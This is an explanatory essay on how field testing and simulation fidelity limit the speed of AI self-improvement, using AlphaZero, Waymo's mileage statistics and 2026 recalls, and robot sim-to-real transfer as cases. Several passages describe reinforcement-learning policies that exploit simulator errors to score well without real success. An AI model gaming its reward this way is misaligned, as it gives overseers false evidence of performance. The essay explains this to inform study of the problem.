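# Real-world testing, simulation fidelity and the speed of AI self-improvement

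## How AI improves AI, and where the outside world enters

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do part or all of the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. A partial version already exists. According to the *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026, AI agents at the leading companies write code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

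Some forecasters expect AI self-improvement to speed up sharply once AI does most of the work. Whether it can depends partly on how long real-world processes take, because many improvements have to come from the real world or hold up in it. A cell culture doesn't grow faster because the biologist is smarter, and a large training run can occupy its chips for months. Simulation can replace some of the waiting where it copies the world closely enough for the purpose.

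### The improvement loop

Each cycle of the loop begins when a person or an AI agent proposes a change. It might be a new network architecture, a better way to select training data, a more efficient training algorithm, or a new scaffold (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps). Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts all of these as software, as opposed to chips.

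Researchers then try the change. Full-size trials are expensive, so they usually begin with a proxy experiment, a small run used to predict the result of a large one. They measure the outcome, typically on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), and drop most of the changes they try. They use the rest in training a successor model. The company then releases the successor, and public use reveals faults and needs that no benchmark covered.

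A new model can start improving AI before its public release. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which draws on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, notes that companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them. Release still matters because the developer learns from it.

The time one trip around the loop takes is called the generation time, a term that Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, borrows from the study of populations and epidemics. It depends on the kind of improvement. An agent can redesign its scaffold in seconds. Improving pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of data, takes months. Replacing extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the printing process behind the most advanced chips, would take decades. The very short loops affect only a small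 part of what makes AI better, and Ord expects them to stop producing gains quickly if everything else stays the same.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes in unusual detail how much of this work AI now does at the company, which makes the Claude models. By May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. Staff also give each new model some code that trains a small AI model and ask it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a real-world training speed-up, because it depends on how inefficient the starting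 code is.

That exercise is close to an ideal case for self-improvement, because a clock and a fixed set of checks can score every attempt immediately, inside the computer. Choosing a research direction is harder to score, and the models are worse at it. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course and asked models for a better next step. Mythos Preview beat the human choice 64% of the time. At another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better than the researcher only about 20% of the time.

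### Good's argument

In an early description of AI improving AI, the British statistician I. J. Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then of a baby, then of "the baby Newton". People would educate this last machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected an explosive development in science to follow.

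The better-known version, which Ord quotes, dates from 1965. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and there would be an "intelligence explosion".

The argument is valid for design, but someone also has to build the design and find out whether it works, which can't be done by thought alone. Good assumes that the machine is superior in "intellectual activities" and doesn't specify how long building and testing would take. Ord makes the related point that even an optimal reasoner would have to perform experiments to gain knowledge.

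Later writers have split Good's idea into several. AISI uses "recursive self-improvement" only for full automation without human intervention, whereas Ord applies it to any level of AI involvement, from slight assistance upwards. Ord's broader definition is more useful for studying speed, because the same slow steps can delay both half-automated and fully automated laboratories. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. People call it fast if it takes months and slow if it takes many years.

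In a software intelligence explosion, progress accelerates through better algorithms and data alone, while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. This case matters here because it excludes the most obviously physical part of AI development, making more and better hardware. Forethought estimates that the computing power needed to train or run a language model of a given ability was already halving about every six months with human researchers doing the work. It argues that fully automating that work could produce dramatically better systems within months on fixed hardware. Forethought considers the main remaining obstacles to be limited computing power, which caps the number of experiments that can run at once, and the time needed to train each new generation. The experts at the CSET workshop reached no consensus on whether progress would accelerate or level off.

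### What only the world can supply

The outside world plays three roles in the loop. People often lump them together as "data" or "testing", but greater intelligence helps with each to a different degree.

AI needs material to learn from, and it can make some of this itself. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published by Transformer, describes how an AI can write mathematics problems, keep the answers that prove correct and train on those. An AI can also practise by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error that makes rewarded actions more likely, in an RL environment, a simulated task with a built-in score. Other material does not exist yet, because experts have not recorded what they know or nobody has run the necessary studies. Progress here depends heavily on sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of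 skill. Transformer puts a teenager's driving practice at around 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less than the self-driving-car company Waymo needed to train its cars. AI could close much of that gap, but no learner can extract a fact that its data do not contain.

Checking that a change works also depends on the outside world. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the field, lists the quality of feedback and independent validation among the central constraints on self-improvement loops. In an experiment that illustrates why, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly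 a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. It took a trial under other conditions to show that this nearly complete success did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

In that case "the world" was a bigger computer job. The outside world here includes anything whose result people have to wait for because nobody can work it out beforehand. Often it is a field test, which is a trial of the system under the conditions in which people will use it.

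Developers also need evidence that rare failures are rare enough, which takes a large number of trials. Suppose a system fails disastrously once in a million uses. A thousand trials will show no failure 99.9% of the time. But a system that fails ten times as often would pass the same number of trials 99% of the time, so a clean record of that length hardly distinguishes the two. Intelligence can't make a short clean record stronger evidence, but it can help developers search for failures deliberately or, where a system is simple enough, prove that they cannot occur.

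### Chess as a perfect simulation

If simulated trials were always as good as real ones, they could meet all three needs at the speed of computers. They are as good in board games, and the standard example is AlphaZero, a program that Silver, Hubert and colleagues built at the AI company DeepMind and described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

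AlphaZero began with random play and no human games to study. It learned by self-play, with the program playing both sides of the board. For each position, a neural network produced a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result. A search procedure used the network to explore promising continuations and produced better move probabilities than the network's initial ones. After the game, training adjusted the network to bring its move probabilities closer to those from the search and its estimates closer to the actual result. The improved network then played the next games.

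AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training. The full training run lasted nine hours and used 44 million games, or about 1,360 a second. Two players would need about 5,000 years to play that many one-hour games without a break. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. The trained program then played 100 games against Stockfish and lost none.

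This was possible because the program had, in the paper's words, "perfect knowledge of the game rules". The rules determine which position follows from each move, when a game is over and who has won, which is all the program needed to know about chess. Because a simulated game is also a real game of chess, simulation fidelity, the closeness of simulated results to real ones for the question being asked, was perfect by construction. Nobody had to test the program in the outside world to see whether what it had learned was correct.

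Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero for each game, though, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. The method was general, but each use required an exact simulator of the game.

Hardly anything outside games and mathematics comes with such a rulebook. Engineers instead write approximate rules for friction, weather or traffic, or they train a world model, a neural network that predicts how an environment will respond to actions and can be used as a simulator. Both methods leave some error, and a system trained in the simulator usually performs worse in reality, a loss called the sim-to-real gap.

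How much a simulator's error matters, and so whether the simulator is good enough, depends on the decision it is used for. Even a chess simulator is perfect only for questions about chess positions, and does not predict how a tired human opponent will play in the last round. A simulated robot arm may be accurate about where the hand ends up but wrong about whether a wet glass slips out of it.

The only way to learn whether a simulator is accurate is to compare it with reality. Two simulators may agree because they share a mistake. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, because a learner with millions of attempts tends to find actions that score well only because of an error in the simulator. The comparison also goes out of date, because a more capable system behaves in new ways and reaches situations where nobody has checked the simulator. Simulation can still save a great deal of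 time if a modest number of real trials justifies a very large number of simulated ones, but it doesn't remove the need for real trials.

### What one slow step does to the whole

Suppose a ten-month development cycle consists of eight months of thinking (having ideas, writing code and analysing results) and two months of tests whose pace is set by the outside world. If AI does the thinking ten times faster, that part shrinks to 0.8 months, but the tests still take two. The whole cycle then takes 2.8 months, which is only about 3.6 times faster.

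| Speed of thinking | Thinking (months) | Testing (months) | Whole cycle (months) | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 8 | 2 | 10 | 1× |
| 4× | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.5× |
| 10× | 0.8 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.6× |
| 100× | 0.08 | 2 | 2.08 | 4.8× |
| Infinite | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5× |

The general rule is Amdahl's law, which comes from computing. If a share p of the original time goes on work that becomes k times faster, and the remainder does not change, then

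overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

As k grows without limit, the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). With p at 0.8 that is five, however fast the thinking becomes.

Anthropic reports that it has already run into this effect, with human review becoming a bottleneck as Claude produced more code. The reported gains are also smaller on measures closer to actual progress. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March 2026 survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed about four times as much output as without AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an estimate from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that the pace at which the models themselves improve has roughly doubled on well-defined tasks.

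Slow steps are not the only explanation for that decline. Lines of code overstate productivity, and Anthropic suspects that the survey answers were somewhat high. The last figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Lorica reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

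The calculation assumes that the amount of testing stays fixed, which may well be wrong. More capable AI might choose its tests better, run more of them side by side or replace some with simulation. If testing fell from two months to one while thinking ran ten times faster, the cycle would take 1.8 months, a speed-up of 5.6. But testing could also grow, because faster thinking produces more candidates to test and because more capable systems take on work in which failures do more harm. With four months of testing, the speed-up would be only 2.1. In this example, halving the testing time shortens the cycle more than making the thinking another ten times faster.

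## Self-driving cars: proving that rare failures are rare

Road crashes killed more than 32,000 Americans in 2013, but Americans drive nearly three trillion miles a year, which works out to about one death per 100 million miles. Because deaths are so rare, a company needs data from a very large number of miles to show that its self-driving cars are at least as safe as human drivers.

### How many miles a proof takes

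Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the American research institute RAND, worked out how much driving this would take. Their benchmark is the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a fleet causes F deaths per mile on average, the probability that it covers n miles without one is (1 − F)^n, which for so small an F almost exactly equals e^(−Fn). The developer wants a clean record so long that a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would achieve it only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−Fn) to 0.05 and F to the human rate gives

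n = −ln(0.05) / F ≈ 3.0 / (1.09 × 10^−8) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. At the time of the study, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars and had covered about 1.3 million miles since 2009.

The 275 million miles are a minimum, because the calculation assumes that nobody dies. A single death along the way raises the requirement to about 435 million. Even then the developer has shown only that the cars are no worse than people. Showing that they are better means telling two very low rates apart, and the formula becomes

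n = a × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − a))²

where h is the human death rate per mile and a is the cars' rate. The 1.645 keeps the chance of a false success at 5%, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. If the cars are 20% safer than people, n comes to about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same hundred cars. If they are 5% safer, it is 215 billion.

Less serious events are commoner and so take fewer miles to measure, as the study's results show:

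| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Event-free miles needed to show a rate no worse than that | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles needed to measure such a rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles needed to show a rate 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

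A bigger improvement takes fewer miles to detect, but a fleet with half the human death rate would still need to drive more than a billion miles to prove it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the cars' safety by test-driving them before sale. They recommended supplementing test drives with simulation, tests of particular scenarios and pilot schemes, but expected some uncertainty to remain. A larger fleet collects the miles sooner, and fleets have grown a great deal since 2016.

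### Waymo's road record

By August 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, and were adding millions more each week. The fleet had reached 4,488 vehicles by November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). At five million miles a week, such a fleet would cover 275 million miles in about a year, but would need more than 40 years to cover 11 billion.

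The weaker of the two proofs is therefore within reach, but only because Waymo first put thousands of cars into service. The fleet gathers evidence while carrying passengers, so fares help pay for the test, but passengers and everyone else on the road are exposed to the failures it is meant to find.

Human drivers would cause about two deaths in 200 million miles. A fleet just as dangerous would have an 11% chance of causing none, so deaths alone can't yet show, at the usual standard of proof, that self-driving cars are safer. Waymo's safety case relies on more common types of crashes. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*, the company cites its own peer-reviewed research and claims ten times fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than human drivers over 127 million miles, and thirteen times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. Rivers notes that Waymo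 has since put the reduction in serious crashes at 95%.

As a fleet gets safer, there are fewer crashes to count, and the margin of error grows relative to the count. In a made-up example, human drivers would have had 100 serious crashes over the same distance in which self-driving cars had ten. The 95% confidence interval for the cars runs from about five to about 18 crashes, so the true reduction could be anything from about fivefold to twentyfold. Either would be a large improvement over human drivers, but a margin that wide matters more when comparing one year's software with the next.

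The choice of benchmark can also shift the result. People often fail to report minor crashes, and Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that would raise the human crash rate from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles. Using the lower figure makes a carefully monitored fleet look worse than it is. But comparison with the national average can favor robotaxis, because a robotaxi company chooses its cities, roads and weather, while the average includes motorcycles and country roads at night. Waymo says it compares its cars with statistically similar human driving. Its record is good evidence that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the roads where they have mostly driven, but weaker evidence about new roads.

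### What a software update does to the evidence

The mileage formulas assume that the driver never changes, but Waymo keeps changing its software, and a change can introduce a fault that earlier miles could not have revealed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a notice to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes such a fault. The cars already had features that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Afterward, the software sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting for a stopped school bus as an obstruction, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

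Waymo put the release on most of its fleet in mid-September. Field monitoring detected the first known case on September 22. Engineers found the cause in October, after noticing that such events had become more frequent, and Waymo installed a corrected version on all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17. The fix took eight weeks from the first known case, during which police issued 12 citations. Waymo reported no collisions.

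Waymo said that the corrected cars handled school buses better than human drivers do. But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that same month, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Another followed on January 12, 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from federal accident investigators, traces it to a different cause. The car stopped correctly and asked a remote human assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. Five human drivers passed the same bus, so Waymo's claim to outperform people may well be true even though its cars kept making the mistake.

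In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had been adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. The fault was common enough to show up on the road within weeks, but a year later the regulator was still trying to determine whether the fix had worked.

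How much of the old record still applies after an update depends on what changed. If a release only makes braking smoother, most of the evidence still applies, but a new method of predicting other road users can affect almost every decision the car makes. A developer that counted only the miles on its current release would rarely have enough to show that its death rate is low. About eleven weeks passed between the August release and the start of the correction, which is 55 million miles at five million miles a week. Even with no deaths, that distance could rule out only death rates above about 5.4 per 100 million miles, five times the human rate. A sharp rise in injuries, however, would be visible before the next release, because human drivers would cause about 42 reported injuries over the same distance.

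### How simulation stretches a road mile

Most road miles are uneventful, and simulation saves time largely by leaving them out. If a car meets a closed freeway lane once in 100,000 miles and mishandles one closure in a thousand, it fails once in 100 million miles, and engineers would need ten billion road miles to see a hundred failures. A simulator can produce the same hundred failures by presenting 100,000 closures one after another. The engineers multiply the failure rate per closure by how often closures occur, do the same for every other kind of situation on their list, and add up the results.

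This can make the problem much smaller, but we can learn how often each situation occurs only from real driving, and any situation missing from the list is left out of the total. The simulated closures must also include whatever makes the car fail at real ones.

The simplest method is to replay sensor data recorded on an earlier drive and see what the new software would have done. In this open-loop test, the surrounding traffic can't respond to the new software. If it brakes where the original car did not, the car behind still moves exactly as it did in the recording. Waymo considers replay insufficient for this reason.

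In closed-loop simulation, the car's actions change what happens next. The driving software receives simulated sensor data and chooses how to steer and brake. The simulator then moves the car, calculates how other road users react and sends the software new sensor data. This lets engineers see whether swerving to avoid one car would have caused a collision with another. It also makes reinforcement learning possible, because the software has to learn from the results of its own actions. But it adds a source of error, since the simulator has to predict how people would have behaved in situations that never happened.

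Waymo has driven tens of billions of simulated miles, roughly a hundred or more for each mile on the road. In February 2026 it introduced a new simulator, the Waymo World Model. Earlier methods reconstructed a scene from a recorded drive, and the picture broke down when the simulated car strayed too far from the original route, because the cameras hadn't recorded what was there. The new model generates the missing parts. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo then trained it further to produce lidar data (laser distance measurements) alongside camera images.

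Engineers can make the simulated car act differently from the real one, rearrange the road and the traffic, or describe a change of weather in words. They can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo car would have sensed there. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant in the road and a flooded residential street. Long scenes are still more difficult because quality is harder to maintain as the simulation runs on, though Waymo says a more efficient version of the model can simulate them with much less computation.

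A general world model helps with the missing items on the list because it can simulate events that no Waymo car has ever met. However, there is no real drive to compare with those simulations. A convincing picture of an elephant is little evidence that the simulated elephant moves like a real one or that its lidar reflections are right.

### Checking the simulator against the road

Waabi, a rival developer, has published a way to measure realism. In *Simulator realism*, Urtasun (2025), who founded and runs the company, argues that a simulator is realistic if the car drives in it as it would have driven in reality, regardless of how the scene looks. Urtasun also rejects the common practice of comparing overall statistics, such as how often the car brakes hard, because the totals might match while the causes differ. For example, the simulated car might brake for pedestrians who aren't there,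 and the real one for scraps of tyre on a highway.

Waabi's method uses pairs of drives. Engineers record a real drive and build a digital copy of it, including the weather, the road surface and the behaviour of everyone nearby. They start the simulator from that copy and let the same version of the driving software take over, usually for some tens of seconds. Then they compare the path the car took in the simulator with the path it took on the road:

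realism score = (1 − average relative distance between the paths) × 100.

Waabi reports a score of 99.7% for its own product. The individual drives it has published are lane changes, merges and a highway exit, which scored between 99.0% and 99.8%.

An average is also a poor guide to rare failures. If 997 of 1,000 simulated drives matched reality perfectly and the other three were completely wrong, with a relative distance of one, the score would still be 99.7%, yet those three might be the only drives that mattered for safety. A developer would need paired tests concentrated on dangerous situations, which are the hardest to record and the least acceptable to stage. But a good score does justify replacing much real driving with simulation within the range of situations that the pairs cover.

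Two academic specialists interviewed by Axios doubt that the industry has done enough of this checking. "You only know world models are good enough through testing," said Missy Cummings of George Mason University, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, who considers it reckless to use simulated data both to build world models and to validate them. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University asked where the "ground truth" was when one AI system tested another. Waymo replied by pointing to its crash record. That record is fair evidence of how the cars have performed, but weaker evidence about the simulator, because a fleet can be safe for reasons unrelated to the simulation.

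Waymo itself stated in August 2026 that "there is no substitute for fully autonomous experience," arguing that driving without a human reveals situations that simulators and human supervisors tend to hide. The company has a commercial interest in that view, since it has far more driverless miles than most competitors and was arguing against those who hope to reach full autonomy by improving driver-assistance systems. Its recalls in 2026 nevertheless support the view.

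### Faults that surfaced on the road in 2026

Waymo issued recalls in 2026 over flooded roads, freeway construction zones, closed freeway lanes and intersections where police direct traffic. All four came after Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles on the road and billions in simulation. The table covers the flood and freeway recalls.

| Fault | First known event | Limits on driving | Software fix across the fleet |
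|---|---|---|---|
| Driving into freeway construction zones | April 11 | From late April, and again from May 19 | June 29 |
| Slowing but not stopping for flooded roads | April 20 | Same day | Still in development on May 6 |
| Driving in closed freeway lanes | October | All freeways, from mid-November | Unfinished at the end of November |

The flood case shows that simulating a hazard does not ensure that a car will handle it safely. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns an empty car that came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross but only slowed down and kept going, so the fault was in its decision rather than its sensors. Two months earlier, Waymo had presented a simulated flood set in a quiet cul-de-sac. A simulation would expose this fault only if testers put the flood on a faster road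 and counted slowing down without stopping as a failure.

The construction-zone failures involved several cars on the same day. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), five cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix on one day in April. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction because the software did not recognise the zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

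Human drivers make different mistakes, but the cars in a fleet run much the same software, so one unusual arrangement of traffic cones can cause every car that reaches it to fail. The mileage formulas assume that failures are independent. When failures cluster, a given number of miles without a failure is weaker evidence of safety than the formulas indicate, because thousands of cars may all fail in a situation that none of them has encountered yet.

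Waymo took its cars off freeways the day after the May incidents, began installing new software on June 16 and returned to freeways on June 25. The new version recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the cars when uncertain. According to Rivers, the cars still had eight more incidents in closed lanes from October to early November, and three more on November 9. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways from November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then suspended freeway driving everywhere. It reported no collisions or injuries in these events.

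A second November recall did follow a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car was obeying a police officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the software by November 6. Earlier in the year, the company had used an officer's hand signals as its example of what vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, could help its cars understand, but this car had followed the signals until it could no longer see them.

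The fixes Waymo completed took six weeks for the May construction-zone failures and eight for the school-bus fault, counted from the incidents that prompted them. Better AI could shorten much of that. Waymo already uses an automated critic to search road and simulated miles for bad driving, and software to label the data before retraining. Finding the cause of the school-bus fault took weeks of engineering that a more capable system might do in an afternoon. Waymo would still have to wait for the first failures to happen, and then for its cars to encounter enough buses or roadworks to show that the correction had worked. The corrected school-bus software took 12 days to reach the whole fleet because Waymo released it in stages, a precaution that makes sense only if simulation might have missed something.

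### Whether safety set the pace

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use self-driving cars as their main example of how the outside world limits the speed of AI development. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare the cars with AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess. Both improve through a feedback loop. Better cars can drive in more realistic conditions, which yields better data for improving the cars further. AlphaZero needed a few hours, while the cars have needed more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to safety, which limited how much larger each round of learning could be than the last.

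The events of 2026 fit this account well. Waymo restricted freeway driving three times between April and November, although it had the cars, the customers and more than enough computing power to learn from the data the cars collected. It had to hold back the driving that would have taught its cars the most about closed lanes, because that driving might have killed someone, whereas DeepMind could have sped up AlphaZero's practice by adding chips.

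The need to prove safety explains less of the two decades as a whole, because for much of that time the models were not good enough. Waymo describes replacing its early specialised modules, such as one to find pedestrians and another to read traffic lights, with a few large models that, like language models, improve with more data and computing. Nobody had such models in 2009, and a larger test fleet would not have produced them. Some of the improvement came from outside the driving business, since Waymo trained its vision-language model with Google's Gemini and its simulator depends on Genie 3. Road testing is therefore outside the loop in which AI improves AI, and slow freeway testing delays robotaxis but not the next general-purpose model.

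Money must also have played a part. Waymo's cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, and in the early years nearly every test car also had a trained operator ready to take over. The cost of hardware and wages limits the size of a fleet however well the cars drive. But much of that cost was due to the danger, since the operators were there for safety and Waymo defends the extra sensors on safety grounds.

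Regulation is even harder to separate from safety. Narayanan and Kapoor don't try to, because they regard regulation as a common way to enforce safety limits. The limits would probably exist without regulation, since Waymo's own safety committee stopped freeway driving in May and the company restricted driving near likely floods on the day of the incident. In November, however, the state acted before the company did.

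The claim is therefore most convincing for the years since the cars became able to drive alone, when the main question has been where they can do so safely. More capable AI would shorten the earlier stage of learning to drive far more than this later stage of proving safety. Examiners license a teenager after a short test partly because insurers and police have decades of records of how people drive. There are no such records for a new kind of driver. Even if it learned as quickly as a teenager, it would need hundreds of millions of miles, or a simulator that people had good reason to trust, to show that it killed no more people than human drivers do.

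## Robots: training in simulation and working in reality

Most useful robots have to grip, push and lift things, whereas a self-driving car avoids touching anything but the road. Contact is much harder to simulate than the look of a street. But robots are a good source of evidence on how well simulation predicts the real world. Dropping a box in a laboratory hurts nobody, so researchers can run the same control program hundreds of times in simulation and in reality and compare the results.

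Researchers call a robot's control program a policy. Many times a second, it uses camera images and other sensor readings to choose the robot's next movement. Researchers train some policies by reinforcement learning, usually in simulation, and others to imitate recordings of people operating the robot by remote control. The newest are generalist policies, which can attempt many tasks from written instructions.

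### Where the sim-to-real gap comes from

A physics simulator advances in small time steps. At each step it calculates the forces on every object and uses them to work out where the object will be at the next step. This works fairly well for a rigid arm moving through empty air, but much less well once the arm touches something. When a rubber fingertip presses on a mug, the rubber flattens, the friction changes with the speed at which the surfaces slide, and the finger may stick, slip and stick again. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) explains that simulators save computing time by treating contact as if it happened at single points and by using simplified rules for friction. As a result, a grasp that holds in simulation can slip in reality.

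Soft materials are harder to simulate accurately than rigid ones. Six numbers give the position and orientation of a rigid block, but a cable or a towel can bend anywhere, and describing its shape may take thousands of numbers. Most robot simulators model everything as rigid, including the robot, although a real robot's frame bends and vibrates under load.

Motors and sensors also differ between simulation and reality. A real motor responds after a delay, has some play in its gears (backlash), and weakens as the battery drains. A simulator that leaves these effects out can produce movements that look right on video but that a real robot would not make, according to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot training data. A simulator also contains the exact positions of all objects, while a real robot must estimate them from noisy images, and its own hand may hide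 the object it is holding. According to *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of dexterous robot hands, poor contact physics also keeps policies from learning to use touch, because simulated touch is so unlike real touch.

Policies trained by reinforcement learning tend to exploit errors in the simulator. If the simulator lets solid objects overlap slightly, for example, a policy may learn a grip that works only because of the overlap.

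However, the simulator doesn't have to be perfect. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the difference between the simulator and the real world from the difference in how well a policy performs in each, and only the difference in performance has to be small. For example, a policy that can cope with a wide range of friction doesn't need a simulator with exactly the right friction.

### Why walking transfers better than handling objects

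Walking benefits most from this tolerance. Modern simulators can run thousands of robots at once on graphics chips, and Aljalbout and colleagues credit this with producing four-legged robots that walk reliably over difficult ground. Simulated training also produced racing drones that beat human champions. It has also worked for some handling tasks, including assembly, but according to the survey, handling is where errors in contact physics do the most harm.

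A racing drone touches nothing, and a walking robot touches mainly the ground, and only with its feet. The most complicated object in the walking robot's simulation is the robot's own body, which engineers can measure once, reusing the measurements in every simulation. Many different footholds work, and if a foot slips, the next step can often correct the error.

A robot that handles objects meets a new shape, weight and surface with almost every object. A few millimetres can decide whether a plug goes into a socket, and a robot can't undo dropping a glass the way a walking robot can correct a bad step with the next one. Both kinds of task are harder to simulate when the result depends more on the details of contact. Walking on loose gravel or deep mud would therefore be harder to simulate than walking on firm ground, and stacking identical boxes would be easier than handling varied objects.

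### Domain randomization and the Rubik's Cube hand

Domain randomization is one way to produce a tolerant policy. Engineers train the policy in many simulated worlds with different friction, weights, delays and lighting. They hope the real world will differ from these simulations no more than the simulations differ from one another.

OpenAI taught a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*). Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, while the policy had to learn how to turn them with five fingers without dropping the cube.

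Their method automatically widened the range of simulated worlds. Each property, such as friction, had a lower and an upper limit. Both limits started at the same value, based where possible on measurements of the real hand, so the policy first trained in a single world. The program then repeatedly chose one property, set it to one of its limits, drew the other properties at random from their current ranges and tested the policy. After enough tests at that limit, it averaged the scores and moved the limit outwards if the policy had done well or inwards if it had done badly. Between tests, the policy trained in worlds drawn from the current ranges, so training became more varied as the policy improved.

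By the end, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (real gravity is 9.8), and the heaviest simulated cube weighed more than four times as much as the lightest. No fixed set of movements could work in all these worlds, but the policy had a memory and learned to adjust to whichever world it was in. In simulated tests, it took about four seconds to flip the cube once it had adjusted, and about 1.6 seconds longer on the first flip.

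Training used roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience, which OpenAI generated over several months with 64 graphics chips and 920 computers. If this took six months, the simulators together generated experience about 26,000 times faster than one real hand could.

On the real hand, the best policy completed the full sequence for a thoroughly scrambled cube in two of ten trials, and at least half of it in six. With only ten trials, the true rate for the full sequence could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Those results relied on a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the policy never completed the full sequence.

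OpenAI also tested its policies on the easier task of turning a plain block to a series of target positions, up to 50 in a row. Here it measured performance in both settings:

| How engineers set the range of simulated worlds | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatically, with about the same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
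| Automatically, with much longer training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The simulator ranked the policies in the top two rows in the wrong order. It tested every policy in simulated worlds much like those the hand-tuned policy had trained in, so that policy's high score mostly reflected familiarity with the test conditions. Real-world results also went out of date. A policy from OpenAI's previous project had averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand, but only 4.0 when the researchers retested it after changing the equipment.

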